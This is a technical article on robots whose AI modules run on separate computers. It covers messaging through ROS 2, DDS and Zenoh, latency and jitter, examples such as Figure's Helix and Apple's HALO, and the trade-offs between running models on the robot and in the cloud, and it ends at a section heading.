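# AI systems built from cooperating modules on separate boards: messaging, reliability and oversight

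## What a split AI architecture is

A split AI architecture divides the control of a robot among several modules, which are programs or neural networks that each do one job and exchange data while the robot works. One module may interpret camera images, another may turn a spoken sentence into a plan, and a third may drive the motors. The modules can all run on one computer, but in many robots they run on several boards. A board here means a separate computer, inside or outside the robot, with its own processor, memory and clock.

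Designers put the modules on separate boards mainly because the modules do such different jobs. A large language model may need data-centre hardware and can take seconds to answer, while a two-legged robot needs new joint commands dozens of times a second. Few computers that fit in a robot's chest can handle both jobs well.

### Fetching a cup

Suppose a person asks a robot in a kitchen for a cup. A speech module turns the sound into text. A language module breaks the request into steps: find a cup, walk to it, grasp it, come back. A memory module supplies the places where the robot has seen cups before. A vision module finds the cup in the current camera image and estimates its distance, and motor modules move the legs, arm and fingers.

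The memory step can also go wrong, since a kitchen usually holds more than one cup. In a trial in *Affordance RAG* (2025), the memory system ranked a green cup standing upright on the counter above a blue one far back on top of the refrigerator and an orange one on its side. The robot fetched the green cup. A variant without one of the scoring steps ranked the less suitable cups higher. If the robot had acted on that ranking, it could have reached for the cup on top of the refrigerator even with its vision and motor modules working correctly.

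Yuan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Being-0*, built a system of this sort for a full-sized humanoid robot. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, runs in the cloud. It describes the scene, checks whether the last step worked and picks the next one. A smaller vision-language model, called the Connector, runs on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX, a compact computer on the robot, and takes about one second per image. It turns the plan into commands the robot can carry out from where it stands. If the plan is "grasp a cup" and the table is across the room, the Connector outputs a command to move towards the table. The walking controller runs on the same Jetson at 50 cycles a second.

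Some designers divide the work less finely. *VLAS* (2025) trained a single network that takes in both speech and camera images, and ran it on a real robot arm. A separate speech module passes a transcript to the next module, and an engineer can read that transcript to check whether the robot misheard "cup" as "cap". A network that takes in sound directly doesn't need a transcript.

### Three kinds of split

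People use the word "split" for three different arrangements, and a claim that holds for one can fail for another.

The mildest form of split runs several programs on one computer. The operating system gives each running program, or process, its own region of memory, so a bug that crashes the vision program leaves the speech program running. The split adds no computing capacity, because the programs share the same processor, and they all stop if the computer loses power.

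In ROS 2, the most widely used open-source framework for building robot software from communicating modules, a designer can wait until the software goes onto the robot to decide whether modules run in separate processes or share one. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Composition* page, separate processes isolate faults and make single modules easier to debug, while a shared process has less overhead and can pass data more efficiently. *Impact of ROS 2 Node Composition in Robotic Systems* (2023) traces the shared-process option to the performance problems of running each module in its own process. So if one module crashes on a robot whose diagram shows ten, the other nine may keep running or crash with it, depending on whether they share its process.

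Separate processors that share memory differ from modules on separate boards. In the Jetson in the humanoid above, for example, the main processor and the graphics processor read and write the same memory. This arrangement adds computing capacity, since a vision network can run on the graphics processor while the main processor keeps the walking controller on schedule. One processor can give the other an image by passing its memory address, so the image can't be lost on a cable, and both can use the same system clock. But they also share a power supply and an operating system, and a failure of either one stops both processors. Heavy memory traffic from one processor can also slow the other.

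Unlike the other two arrangements, separate boards on a network have separate clocks and can lose messages. Every clock drifts a little, so the same timestamp on two boards can refer to different moments unless something keeps the clocks aligned. Messages can also arrive late or out of order. A missing reply looks the same whether the other board crashed, the cable came loose or the answer is just slow.

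Many home and research robots work this way. Hello Robot's *Introducing Stretch AI!*, which announced a toolkit for a home robot that picks up objects on spoken request, lists an external machine with a graphics processor as part of the equipment. In Hello Robot's *stretch4 grasping demo*, the robot runs one program that receives commands and another that sends out images and states, while the perception system runs on a remote desktop computer. The desktop counts as one of the robot's boards even though it sits in another room, and the network between them is also part of the robot.

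The usual diagram of a robot's software doesn't show which kind of split the software has. *ROS core concepts*, a TU Delft teaching manual, uses the example of a ball-following robot, drawn as four modules (two that handle devices and two that run algorithms) with three channels between them. Such a graph reveals a lot about a system, as the manual says, but it would look the same whether the four modules ran in one process, in four processes, or on four boards. Anyone judging a robot also needs a drawing that shows which board each module runs on.

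### How modules exchange messages

Middleware is the software layer that finds the modules, carries messages between them and applies delivery rules. Tsardoulias and Mitkas (2017), in *Robotic frameworks, architectures and middleware comparison*, describe it as the glue that holds the modules together. ROS 2 includes such a layer, which uses DDS or Zenoh to carry the messages, and offers three communication patterns.

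Publish-subscribe suits continuous data, such as camera images or joint positions. A module publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and every module subscribed to the topic receives them. The ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* page calls this arrangement anonymous because a receiving module does not generally depend on which module sent the data, although it can find out. Engineers can therefore replace one vision module with another without changing the other modules. They can also record a topic without interrupting anything, since the recorder is another subscriber.

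Because modules publish anonymously, the motor module will by default accept both streams if two modules publish on the topic that carries motor commands. The middleware enforces the type of each field, so text cannot arrive where a number belongs, but it cannot automatically check what a value means. For example, the standard message for a motion sensor gives angular velocity in radians per second. If a module fills that field with degrees per second, the message passes the type check, and every subscriber reads a rotation about 57 times too fast.

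Request-reply, which ROS 2 calls a service, suits short questions. The language module might ask the memory module for the last known position of a cup and wait for the answer. Because the sender generally waits, the ROS 2 documentation's *Services* page restricts services to computations that return quickly. It also allows only one server per service name, and if two exist, it is undefined which one will receive a request. A designer therefore can't guard against a crash dependably by running a second copy of the memory module on another board under the same service name.

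Grasping the cup takes several seconds and may need to stop halfway, so it calls for the third pattern, a long-running action. One module sends a goal, and the other accepts it, reports progress and returns a result at the end. The sender can cancel the goal, and the module doing the work can abort it. Whoever wrote the receiving module decides what happens when a second goal arrives before the first has finished. In the ROS 2 tutorial *Understanding actions*, a simulated turtle drops its first rotation and starts the second, but another module might reject the new goal or hold it until the first is done. If a person says "no, the blue one" while the arm is reaching for the green cup, that choice determines how the robot responds.

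Actions are also harder to monitor than topics. The command that prints an action's traffic works only after a developer has turned on introspection for the modules involved. Introspection is off by default, so a team that wants to read all the traffic later has to turn it on in advance.

### Delay, and models that run at different speeds

Latency is the time a step or message takes, such as the time between the camera board sending an image and the vision board receiving it. Jitter is the variation in that time. If every cup position reaches the arm controller 40 milliseconds late, the controller can correct for the delay by working out where a moving cup will be 40 milliseconds later. But if the delay varies between 10 and 90 milliseconds, a fixed correction will sometimes be too large and sometimes too small, even if the average is still 40 milliseconds.

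On request, ROS 2 can measure the age of each message at arrival and the time between one message and the next. According to the *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* page of the ROS 2 documentation, the software calculates the age from the message's timestamp and reports the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of both measurements. The age can be wrong when the modules are on separate boards, because the timestamp comes from one clock and the arrival time from another. If the receiving clock is 5 milliseconds ahead, every message looks 5 milliseconds older than it is.

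Many recent robots pair a large, slow neural network with a small, fast one. The large network, or slow model, interprets the scene and the instruction at most a few times a second. The small network, or fast policy, issues movement commands many times a second (a "policy" is a rule that maps observations to actions). Developers often call the slow model System 2 and the fast policy System 1, as Figure does in Helix, its humanoid controller. Between outputs from the slow model, the fast policy keeps the robot's hand moving, using the latest guidance it has.

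That guidance can be a sentence or a named skill, which a person can read in a log. It can also be a latent vector, a list of numbers that one network produces and passes to another, with no fixed human-readable meaning. The numbers might encode the cup's position, its fragility and the direction of approach, mixed together in a way that only the receiving network has learned to use. An engineer who records every number may therefore not be able to tell whether the vector concerns the green cup or the blue one.

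### Two earlier systems

Roboticists were splitting robots' software across computers well before any of these models existed. *Multi-Modal Human-Machine Communication for Instructing Robot Grasping Tasks*, a 2002 conference paper by McGuire, Fritsch and colleagues from Bielefeld University, described a robot arm and three-fingered hand that picked up objects on spoken request. Its software ran as many parallel processes on several workstations, and these communicated through a purpose-built message system called DACS. The modules were written in different programming languages and worked on quite different principles.

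A person would say "take the red cube" and perhaps point. The speech modules analysed the sentence, and the word "red" made the attention system more likely to aim the cameras at red things. An integration module stored what the cameras had recently fixed on and combined it with the words and gesture, using a probabilistic model that allowed for errors in speech and object recognition. If this did not identify the object, the dialogue module asked for a new instruction and gesture. Otherwise control passed to the arm and hand, which used local feedback from a wrist camera and fingertip sensors, retried after a failed grasp, and reported back on success.

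McGuire and colleagues could rearrange their system quickly because its modules were loosely coupled through messages. For example, they first built a fingertip detector to find where the robot should put an object down, then reused it to teach the arm whole paths by pointing. But they reported that putting the modules together was a major challenge, and that most modules were much more powerful alone than in the combined system. They also had trouble measuring how well the whole system worked, and at the time of writing they were still adding a module to monitor it and record its actions.

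Six years later the same ideas appeared in a product. *The NAO humanoid* (Gouaillier, Hugel and colleagues, 2008) describes a 57-centimetre-tall walking robot from the French company Aldebaran-Robotics. Its main processor was in the head. A microcontroller in the torso passed data between the head and smaller microcontrollers that drove the motors. The low-level control updated every millisecond, and the high-level decision loop could run every 20 milliseconds.

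NAO's software modules could run on the robot or on other computers, and a programmer could call one without considering where it was. That is convenient, but it hides the difference between a call within one program and a call across a wireless network, where the answer may not come. A core module called ALMemory gave the others a shared store of variables, where they could add and inspect values. It was a good place for an engineer to start when trying to find out what information the robot was working from.

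The designers dealt with network delay by sending motor commands ahead of time. Each command carried a target value and the time at which it applied. Every 20 milliseconds, a real-time module calculated the current value by interpolating linearly between the previous command and the next. If one command puts the elbow at 10 degrees at 1,000 milliseconds and the next puts it at 20 degrees at 1,100, the motor gets 14 degrees at 1,040. Delays do no harm as long as commands arrive before they apply. But the sender has to know the movement in advance, so the method works less well for a hand reaching for a cup that someone has just moved. It suited the NAO of 2008, which did not yet use sensor readings to correct its walk and stayed upright only on reasonably flat ground.

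### Two expectations

People may expect splitting a system into modules to make it safer and easier to understand. A fault should stay in the module or board where it began, and people should be able to record and read the messages between modules to find, for example, where "green cup" became "blue cup". The designs of ROS 2 and NAO's shared memory partly reflect this expectation.

The opposing expectation is that each added module or link can also fail, and that the whole system can no longer be observed from a single place. Errors accumulate along a chain of modules. If five modules each work correctly 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are correct only about 77 percent of the time. Each board keeps its own log, timed by its own clock. A recorder that subscribes to a topic stores the messages that reached it, which may not be the same ones that reached the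 motors.

The humanoid from the cup example gives some support to both. Yuan and colleagues blame "compounding errors" and uneven latency for the poor results when a large model is joined directly to a set of motor skills. Their robot's completion rate on a bottle-fetching task was zero without the Connector and 90 percent with it. The extra module therefore made the robot far more reliable, which would not be expected from a simple count of parts. However, the comparison was with a cruder split, so it does not show how an undivided system would have done.

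Suppose the camera board restarts just as the hand closes on the cup. Ideally, the arm board detects that images have stopped, holds the arm still, and leaves a record with a clear gap. But the arm might instead keep closing around the place where the cup was half a second ago, while each board's log shows that board working normally.

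## Dividing the work among boards

If the camera board restarts while a robot's hand is closing on a cup, the arm can hold still only if its control program runs on another board. The designer decides which programs need separate boards when dividing up the work, preferably before buying any computers.

The designer first lists the robot's tasks and records how often each must run, the longest delay it can tolerate, how much memory and power it needs, and what happens if it stops or gives a wrong answer. The designer then puts tasks that must share data quickly on the same board and tasks that must not fail together on different boards.

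### Listing the tasks

The rates in the table below come from recent humanoid robots and are a realistic starting point. Figure's *Helix* gives the rates for arm movement and scene understanding, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which describes its successor, gives the rate for balance. The rates for motion planning and language come from HALO, an Apple system that Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) present in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*.

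The memory column counts only each model's stored parameters, at two bytes per parameter. The language model's parameters take half a byte each because HALO runs it in a compressed format. The 333-millisecond deadline also comes from HALO. The other delays and all the power figures are rough estimates for the cup-fetching robot, and a designer should replace them with measurements.

| Task | Rate | Longest tolerable delay | Memory | Power | If it stops or goes wrong |
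|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and motor control | 1 kHz | 1 ms | 20 MB (10 million parameters) | A few watts | The robot falls |
| Arm and hand movement | 200 Hz | 5 ms | 160 MB (80 million) | About 10 W | The hand misses or crushes the cup |
| Scene understanding | 7–9 Hz | A few hundred ms | 14 GB (7 billion) | Tens of watts | The hand reaches for the wrong cup |
| Whole-body motion planning | 3 Hz | 333 ms | 4 GB (2 billion) | Tens of watts | The robot follows an outdated plan |
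| Memory of objects and places | On request | About 1 s | Grows with use | A few watts | The robot looks in the wrong place |
| Language and task planning | About 0.5 Hz | Several seconds | 18 GB (35 billion) | Tens of watts, in bursts | The robot waits or starts the wrong task |

For the fast tasks, the tolerable delay is about one cycle, because the next command is then due. For the slower ones, it depends on how quickly objects move. If someone slides the cup along the counter at 20 centimetres a second, and the fingers have 2 centimetres to spare, the cup position used to control the hand must be less than 100 milliseconds old. A scene model that produces 8 outputs a second, or one every 125 milliseconds, can't reliably supply that. The arm policy therefore needs its own access to the camera images, which is a reason to put it on the board that receives them.

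A model's parameter count predicts its memory use well but its speed poorly. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed several vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into robot movements, on computers small enough to fit in a robot. Parameter count explained at most 15 percent of the variance in latency (on a logarithmic scale). Latency instead tracked the number of passes a model makes to generate its movements. The designer should therefore time each model on the intended board and include the time the main processor takes to prepare the images.

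### Grouping and separating

HALO gives an example on a real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid with two computers. One, a Jetson Orin NX, runs the motion tracker, a network that turns a planned movement into joint targets 50 times a second while keeping the robot upright. It also runs a small network that estimates depth from the camera images, because the tracker needs the positions of the floor and furniture. The depth data passes between the two programs in memory rather than over a cable.

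The other computer, a Mac mini in an enclosure on the robot's back, runs the motion planner and the language model. Both are large and slow, and neither has to keep the robot from falling from one moment to the next. About three times a second, the planner sends the tracker a plan for the next five seconds, consisting of 150 frames of 36 numbers each. If the Mac mini crashed, the tracker would still have several seconds of movement to follow. That could be enough time to stop the robot, if someone had programmed the tracker to do so.

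The planner and the language model compete for the Mac mini's one graphics processor (GPU). Hu and colleagues wrote a scheduler that lets an urgent motion plan interrupt the language model partway through a calculation, but reserves at least 60 percent of the GPU's time for the language model. On the Jetson, they gave the tracker its own processor cores and a real-time operating system kernel to keep other programs from delaying it. HALO succeeded in 91 percent of 360 trials in six homes not used in its training. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the second computer contributed.

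The two grouping rules can conflict. The arm policy needs camera images quickly, which favours putting it on the vision board, but a crash on that board must not leave the arm moving. One solution is to keep the policy on the vision board and give the board that drives the motors a much simpler program, which can only slow the arm and hold it still.

Separate boards can also fail together if they depend on the same part. Two computers powered by one voltage converter will both shut down when it fails, and two that communicate through one network switch will lose contact when the switch fails. The designer should add converters, switches and cooling fans to the list and mark which boards depend on each.

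### Figure's Helix

Figure announced Helix in 2025 as a controller for a humanoid's whole upper body, including the head, torso, wrists and individual fingers. Helix pairs a slow model with a fast policy and runs each on its own GPU.

The slow model, System 2, has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second. It takes a camera image, wrist and finger positions, and a command in ordinary language, and condenses what matters for the task into one latent vector. The fast policy, System 1, has 80 million parameters. It combines the latest vector with the newest image and body positions, and outputs movement targets 200 times a second. It also estimates how much of the task is complete, which helps in starting the next behaviour at the right time.

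System 2 writes its vector into shared memory, and System 1 reads the latest one there, so it never has to wait. System 1 issues between 22 and 29 sets of targets for each new vector. If someone nudges the green cup as the hand approaches, System 1 can follow the cup in its own images. But if the person says "no, the blue one", the hand will keep heading for the green cup until System 2 produces a new vector. If System 2 crashed, its last vector would stay in memory, and System 1 could keep using it indefinitely unless another program checked the vector's age. Figure's announcement doesn't mention such a check.

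Figure describes two GPUs in each robot but does not say they are on separate boards. The shared memory suggests they may belong to one computer. If so, Helix gains computing capacity from the split but little protection from a crash or power failure.

Figure trained the two networks together, using errors in the movements of the fast policy, System 1, to adjust the slow model, System 2, as well. During training, it offset the two networks' inputs in time to match the delay on the real robot. This timing makes the division of work harder to change later. For example, if an engineer moved System 2 to a distant server, System 1 would receive older vectors than the ones it was trained on. Joint training also limits the freedom to improve each system separately, which Figure lists as an advantage of the design, because System 1 has learned to use the vectors of one particular System 2.

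About a year later, Figure added a faster layer, System 0, in Helix 02. This 10-million-parameter network outputs motor commands at 1,000 Hz. System 1 now supplies joint targets for the whole body, still at 200 Hz, and System 0 carries them out while keeping the robot balanced. System 0 takes joint positions and body motion as input, but no images, so in principle it could keep the robot standing if the cameras and both larger models stopped. Figure doesn't report testing this or say which processor runs System 0.

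The System 0 network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. That much code is hard to check, but after a fall an engineer could step through it to find the rule that moved a leg, which isn't possible with the network because it has no such rules.

In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 separate actions and no human help. These are the company's own claims, and neither announcement includes the number of failed attempts or how often one of the networks stopped responding. They are therefore evidence that a layered controller can do the job, but not that the layers make it more reliable.

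### Where memory should run

Memory is harder to place than motor control, because almost every module uses it. The vision module stores where it saw the cup, the language module reads that position, and the navigation module uses the position of the table. Keeping all of this memory on one board would be simple, but every camera image would then have to travel there.

Peller-Konrad, Kartmann and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* that each memory should stay on the machine that produces its data. They built such a system for the ARMAR humanoid robots at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, as part of the ArmarX software framework. Recordings from one of these robots contained about 36 megabytes of data per second, most of it images. The camera software and the image memory therefore run on the same computer, which has special hardware for vision.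 A detector can read the images there and pass on only the name and position of an object such as a cup.

Each type of memory in ArmarX runs as a separate program, called a memory server. When a server starts, it registers with a central directory, where other modules can find it by name. When new data arrives, the server sends out a short notice of which entries have changed, without the entries themselves. Modules that need a changed entry, such as the new position of a cup, then request it, so the data goes only to them.

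Peller-Konrad and colleagues found that data took longer to pass through the memory than through a direct connection or a publish-subscribe channel. For a small record of 33 bytes, a module could still fetch new data more than 160 times a second. They expected the delay to halve in many cases if the program producing the data also served as its memory, because the data would cross the network once instead of twice. The emergency stop and the checks that keep the robot from hitting itself need data at higher rates, so they can use direct channels that bypass the memory.

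Distributing the memory also changes what is lost when a board fails. If the vision board fails, the robot loses its recent images but may still have the cup's last position on another board. The central directory is a weak point, because a module that restarts while the directory is down can't look up the memories it needs. The long-term records that people need to investigate a mistake are spread over several disks, one for each machine that runs a memory server. But each entry can refer to the data it came from, so an engineer can trace a wrong cup position back to the original image.

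### On the robot, on a nearby server or in the cloud

A board can also sit outside the robot. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) compares on-robot and server chips using VLA-Perf, a program that estimates how long a vision-language-action model takes to run on different hardware. The team works at NVIDIA, which sells the chips it compares.

VLA-Perf divides a model into steps. Each step has to perform some number of arithmetic operations and move some number of bytes between memory and processor, and the program assumes that the slower of the two sets the pace:

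time for a step = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second)

VLA-Perf adds up the time for each step and the time for data to cross the network. The main example is π0, a widely used model with 2.7 billion parameters. The part of π0 that generates movements has about 290 million parameters, or 0.59 gigabytes at two bytes each. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, can read 270 gigabytes a second from memory, so it takes about 2.2 milliseconds to read these parameters once. π0 reads them ten times per output, which accounts for 22 of the 26 milliseconds that VLA-Perf predicts for this part. Because most of the time goes to reading memory, a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would hardly help.

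The next table gives the predicted time from camera image to movement command for π0. The B100 is a data-centre GPU.

| Where the model runs | Connection | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | None | 53 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | 10-gigabit Ethernet | 3.3 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | WiFi 7 | 8.4 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | 5G | 28 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | 4G | 73 ms |
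| Cloud (B100) | Wired, with a fast route | 23 ms |
| Cloud (B100) | 4G, with a slow route | 273 ms |

On these figures, the robot's own computer is faster only when the connection is poor or the data centre is far away. The data centre's speed advantage grows with model size. A version of π0 with 9.1 billion parameters would produce about 4 outputs a second on the Jetson Thor and 74 on the B100.

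These are predictions from a formula, and they are optimistic. In the team's test, a carefully tuned version of π0 on a consumer GPU reached 73 to 83 percent of the speed VLA-Perf predicted. The formula also uses a fixed delay for each network, which leaves out jitter and lost messages. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared a Jetson Thor with servers reached over WiFi 7 and found latency up to about three times lower on the servers. VLA-Perf predicts a sixfold difference for π0 on a B100 over the same type of connection, though the two comparisons used different models and server chips.

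A system can have a high output rate and still have a long delay. If the robot sends new images without waiting for earlier answers, VLA-Perf predicts that the slow 4G cloud connection can deliver about 50 outputs a second instead of 3.7. Each output still depends on an image at least 273 milliseconds old. A designer who checks only the rate might accept this system for a task that needs fresh data.

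Splitting a single network between robot and server did badly in the predictions. If the server runs the large vision-language part of π0 and the robot generates the movements, the server has to send a large block of intermediate results for every output. That transfer alone takes 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7, and the split is slower overall than running everything on the robot. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) divides the work so that the robot doesn't have to wait for the transfer. The cloud model supplies planning features, which may be out of date. On the robot, a small vision network extracts features from the current image, and a separate network combines both sets of features to produce movements.

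Limited battery power is another reason to run models on a server. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026) reports that a humanoid's battery stores about 2 kilowatt-hours and that a current data-centre GPU draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. Such a GPU would empty the battery in under two hours even if the robot never moved. Even the smaller GPUs that fit in a robot use a lot of power. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* cites earlier work in which running the model on the robot shortened battery life by up to about 45 percent. *Offload or Overload* (2026), a study of robots that move around and handle objects, examined accuracy, execution time and battery life and also found a case for moving the models off the robot.

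By 2026, robot developers had not settled on whether to run their models on the robot or elsewhere. Figure advertises Helix as running entirely on the robot. Apple's HALO can too, although its operators can replace the local language model with a larger one over the internet. Chiam and colleagues report that Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, runs its newer π0.7 on a data-centre GPU outside the robot. They also report that NVIDIA's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters, needs two such GPUs to reach about 7 outputs a second.

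Research teams often keep only the fastest control on the robot. In *TANGO* (2026), a server runs the large model every half second, while a Jetson on the humanoid runs the motion tracker. *FRoM-W1* (2026) wirelessly connects a workstation with two GPUs to Unitree humanoids, whose onboard computers run the control policy. In *Being-M0.7* (2026), even the policy runs on an external workstation, and a low-level controller on the robot carries out its commands. These designs may suit a laboratory better than a home, because a laboratory can put a workstation next to the robot and send someone to restart it.

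One server can also support many robots, which lowers the cost but means they can all fail at once. Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero on a recent data-centre GPU and estimated that it could serve seven robots. Each response from the server contains 1.6 seconds of movement, and 99 percent of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds. They assumed a fast local network and did not check whether the robots would still do their tasks well at the settings used. At that rate, a server with eight of these GPUs would serve 56 robots, and if it failed, all of them would run out of instructions within about 1.6 seconds.

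There is much less evidence on how often such failures happen. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published studies, found that almost all the evidence on moving computing from robots to nearby or remote servers came from testbeds. None of the core studies it covered had evaluated how reliable such a system was in everyday use.

### The case for a single board

When all the modules run on a single board, there is no cable or wireless link between them that can fail. One clock stamps every message, so an engineer can put log entries in order without correcting for drift between clocks. The *TANGO* team, by contrast, had to choose one machine, the server, as the clock for the whole system. Debugging a single board is also simpler, because one spare computer is enough to reproduce a fault.

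When a robot needs all its boards to finish a job, each extra board is one more part that can fail. A second board can still prevent a fall when the first one fails, but it doesn't make the robot more likely to finish a job such as delivering a cup.

A second board may not make the robot much faster. VLA-Perf includes estimates for a two-speed version of π0, in which the slow model runs at most five times a second and the fast part runs as often as it can. These estimates are rougher than the other results because Jiang and colleagues knew of no widely used open-source system of this type to model. They assumed, for example, that combining new images with the slow model's output takes no time.

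On one Jetson Thor, the slow model takes 20.3 milliseconds per run and the fast part takes 32.3. Running the slow model five times a second takes about 100 milliseconds, which leaves about 900 for the fast part, enough for 27.8 runs. Moving the slow model to a second board would free those 100 milliseconds, but by the same arithmetic this would only raise the fast part to 31 runs a second.

The result changes with a larger slow model. VLA-Perf predicts that latency grows roughly in proportion to model size when the design stays the same, so a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 71 milliseconds per run. At eight runs a second, it would occupy more than half of the Jetson's time, and the fast part would drop to about 13 runs a second. The fast part would also have to wait up to 71 milliseconds whenever the slow model was running, unless a scheduler could interrupt the slow model as HALO's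 does. A second processor becomes worth having at this point, though it may only need to be a second GPU on the same board.

A designer can begin with one main board, run every module on it at full load, and compare each module's longest delay with its limit in the task list. If a module misses its limit and a smaller model or a better scheduler doesn't help, it needs another processor. The low-level motor controllers and the emergency stop belong on separate hardware from the start, because they have to keep working if the main board fails.

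## Choosing the network link and the middleware

Camera images usually make up most of the data sent between boards, so a designer choosing the links can begin with the cameras.

### How much data the cameras produce

An uncompressed colour image uses 24 bits per pixel. At 30 frames a second, two common image sizes need:

1920 × 1080 × 24 × 30 ≈ 1.49 Gbit/s

640 × 480 × 24 × 30 ≈ 221 Mbit/s

Gigabit Ethernet, the usual wired link between computers, carries at most 1 Gbit/s, and packet headers take up a few percent of that. It can't carry even one uncompressed stream at 1920 by 1080. Four streams at 640 by 480 add up to 885 Mbit/s, which would fit but leave almost no room for other messages.

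On gigabit Ethernet, a 1920 by 1080 frame also takes about 50 milliseconds to cross the cable, and a 640 by 480 frame takes about 7. In the earlier example of a cup sliding along a counter, the hand needed a position less than 100 milliseconds old. Sending the larger frame would use up half of that time before the vision module started work.

JPEG compression at a realistic ratio of ten to one shrinks the larger stream to about 149 Mbit/s, but both boards spend processor time on every frame, and the vision module receives a slightly degraded image. Video formats such as H.264 compress further by storing only the changes between frames, but one lost packet can then spoil every frame until the next complete one. Sending fewer frames may be simpler. A vision model that runs eight times a second can use only eight frames a second, which need about 400 Mbit/s uncompressed at 1920 by 1080.

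Running the vision module on the camera's board, as ArmarX allows, reduces network traffic the most because only the module's results cross the network. HALO's motion plans, at 150 frames of 36 numbers three times a second, need about 0.5 Mbit/s if each number takes four bytes, roughly 1/2,900 of the larger video stream. But an engineer working from another board then sees only the reported cup position, and can check it against the image only if the vision board also stores the image.

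### Why motors use field buses

Motor commands are small, but they have to arrive on time. An Ethernet switch queues packets when several need to leave on the same cable. A motor command queued behind a tenth of a 1920 by 1080 frame waits 5 milliseconds, long enough for the balance network in Figure's Helix 02 to issue five new commands. Priority rules in the switch can shorten the wait, but someone has to set them up correctly on every device.

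A field bus is a network for devices such as motors and sensors, with strict rules about which device may send when. On CAN (Controller Area Network), which carmakers have used for decades, all devices share one pair of wires. Every message starts with an identifier. If two devices start sending together, the device whose message has the lower identifier continues and the other tries again later. The most urgent message, if given the lowest identifier, therefore waits for at most one other message to finish.

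CAN is slow, however. The classic version runs at up to 1 Mbit/s, and a message with the maximum 8 bytes of data can take about 135 microseconds to send, so seven fit into a millisecond. If every motor receives one command and sends one reply per millisecond, a single CAN bus can serve three motors. A humanoid with 30 joints would need ten buses, a lower command rate or a newer version of CAN with larger messages.

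EtherCAT, which uses Ethernet cables, handles many motors better. One frame travels through all the motor controllers in turn, and each reads its command and writes its reply as the frame passes. With 16 bytes for each of 30 motors, the frame takes about 40 microseconds to send at 100 Mbit/s, plus a small delay at each controller.

Both buses give up flexibility for predictable timing. An engineer fixes the devices and messages in advance, so a new module can't simply subscribe to a joint position. On a ROS 2 robot, a program on one board usually takes commands from a topic, writes them to the bus and publishes the joint positions that come back. Carmakers have been adding Ethernet alongside their field buses. *Automotive Middleware Performance* (Klüner, Hegerath and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the data from additional sensors and to software whose connections can change while it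 runs.

### How DDS delivers a message

Most of the middleware that ROS 2 supports implements DDS (Data Distribution Service), a standard with a long history in aerospace and defence. The main alternative is Zenoh, a newer system with its own protocol. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains how both work. One of the survey's four authors, Angelo Corsaro, belongs to the Zenoh project, which may bias its comparisons of the two.

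Suppose the vision board publishes the position of a cup and the arm board subscribes to it. With DDS, this happens as follows:

1. Each process joins the network as a "participant" and announces itself at regular intervals. By default it uses multicast, which delivers one packet to many receivers.
2. Participants that have found each other exchange lists of their publishers and subscribers, including topic names, data types and delivery settings.
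3. DDS connects a publisher to a subscriber if the topic name and type match and the settings are compatible.
4. The vision board converts the position into a standard sequence of bytes (serialisation) and sends it, usually over UDP, a protocol that doesn't confirm arrival.
5. On a reliable topic, the publisher numbers its messages, keeps copies and regularly announces which numbers it holds. The subscriber replies with the numbers it is missing, and the publisher sends those messages again.

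DDS calls the announcement in the last step a heartbeat but uses it to find lost messages, whereas a watchdog uses heartbeats to find dead modules.

Publishing a message can delay the module that sends it. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes in Fast DDS, a widely used DDS implementation. In synchronous mode, the publishing code waits until Fast DDS has sent the message. In asynchronous mode, a separate thread sends it, so the code can continue immediately, but the message may arrive later. A module that publishes large images and also runs a control loop would do better with asynchronous mode.

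DDS needs no central computer, so the remaining participants can still find each other after any one of them crashes. However, discovery creates background traffic. Lee and colleagues cite a proof that the number of discovery transfers grows with the number of publishers and subscribers multiplied by the number of participants. Ten processes with 20 publishers and subscribers each give 200 × 10 = 2,000, while twenty such processes give 400 × 20 = 8,000, four times as many.

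### How Zenoh delivers a message

In Zenoh, each process opens a session. ROS 2's default configuration turns multicast off, and sessions connect to a Zenoh router, a separate program through which they discover each other. Publishers and subscribers then declare the names they use, such as "robot/vision/cup". A subscriber can also subscribe to a pattern, such as everything under "robot/vision". Zenoh connects publishers and subscribers whose names match, without comparing their delivery settings.

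Zenoh can send data directly between two sessions or through routers. *RMW Zenoh An alternative middleware for ROS 2*, a 2024 slide deck from the ROS developers' conference ROSCon, lists TCP as the protocol Zenoh uses for both discovery and data in ROS 2. TCP detects and resends lost packets. Zenoh also has a reliable channel, which numbers messages and tracks which ones have arrived. The publisher chooses whether Zenoh drops a message or makes the sender wait when a queue fills up, and that choice applies at every router along the way.

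The router cuts discovery traffic, but it can fail, and Lee and colleagues call such intermediaries a single point of failure for connections to the outside. A person watching the router also won't see data that boards exchange directly, such as the cup's position if it passes straight between the vision and arm boards.

Zenoh and DDS also store old messages differently. A DDS publisher can keep past messages in its own memory and send them to subscribers that join late, but it loses them when it restarts unless the system has a separate storage service. Zenoh can keep stored values in an independent program, so a restarted arm module could look up the cup's last position even if the vision module had also crashed.

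### Inside one board and on microcontrollers

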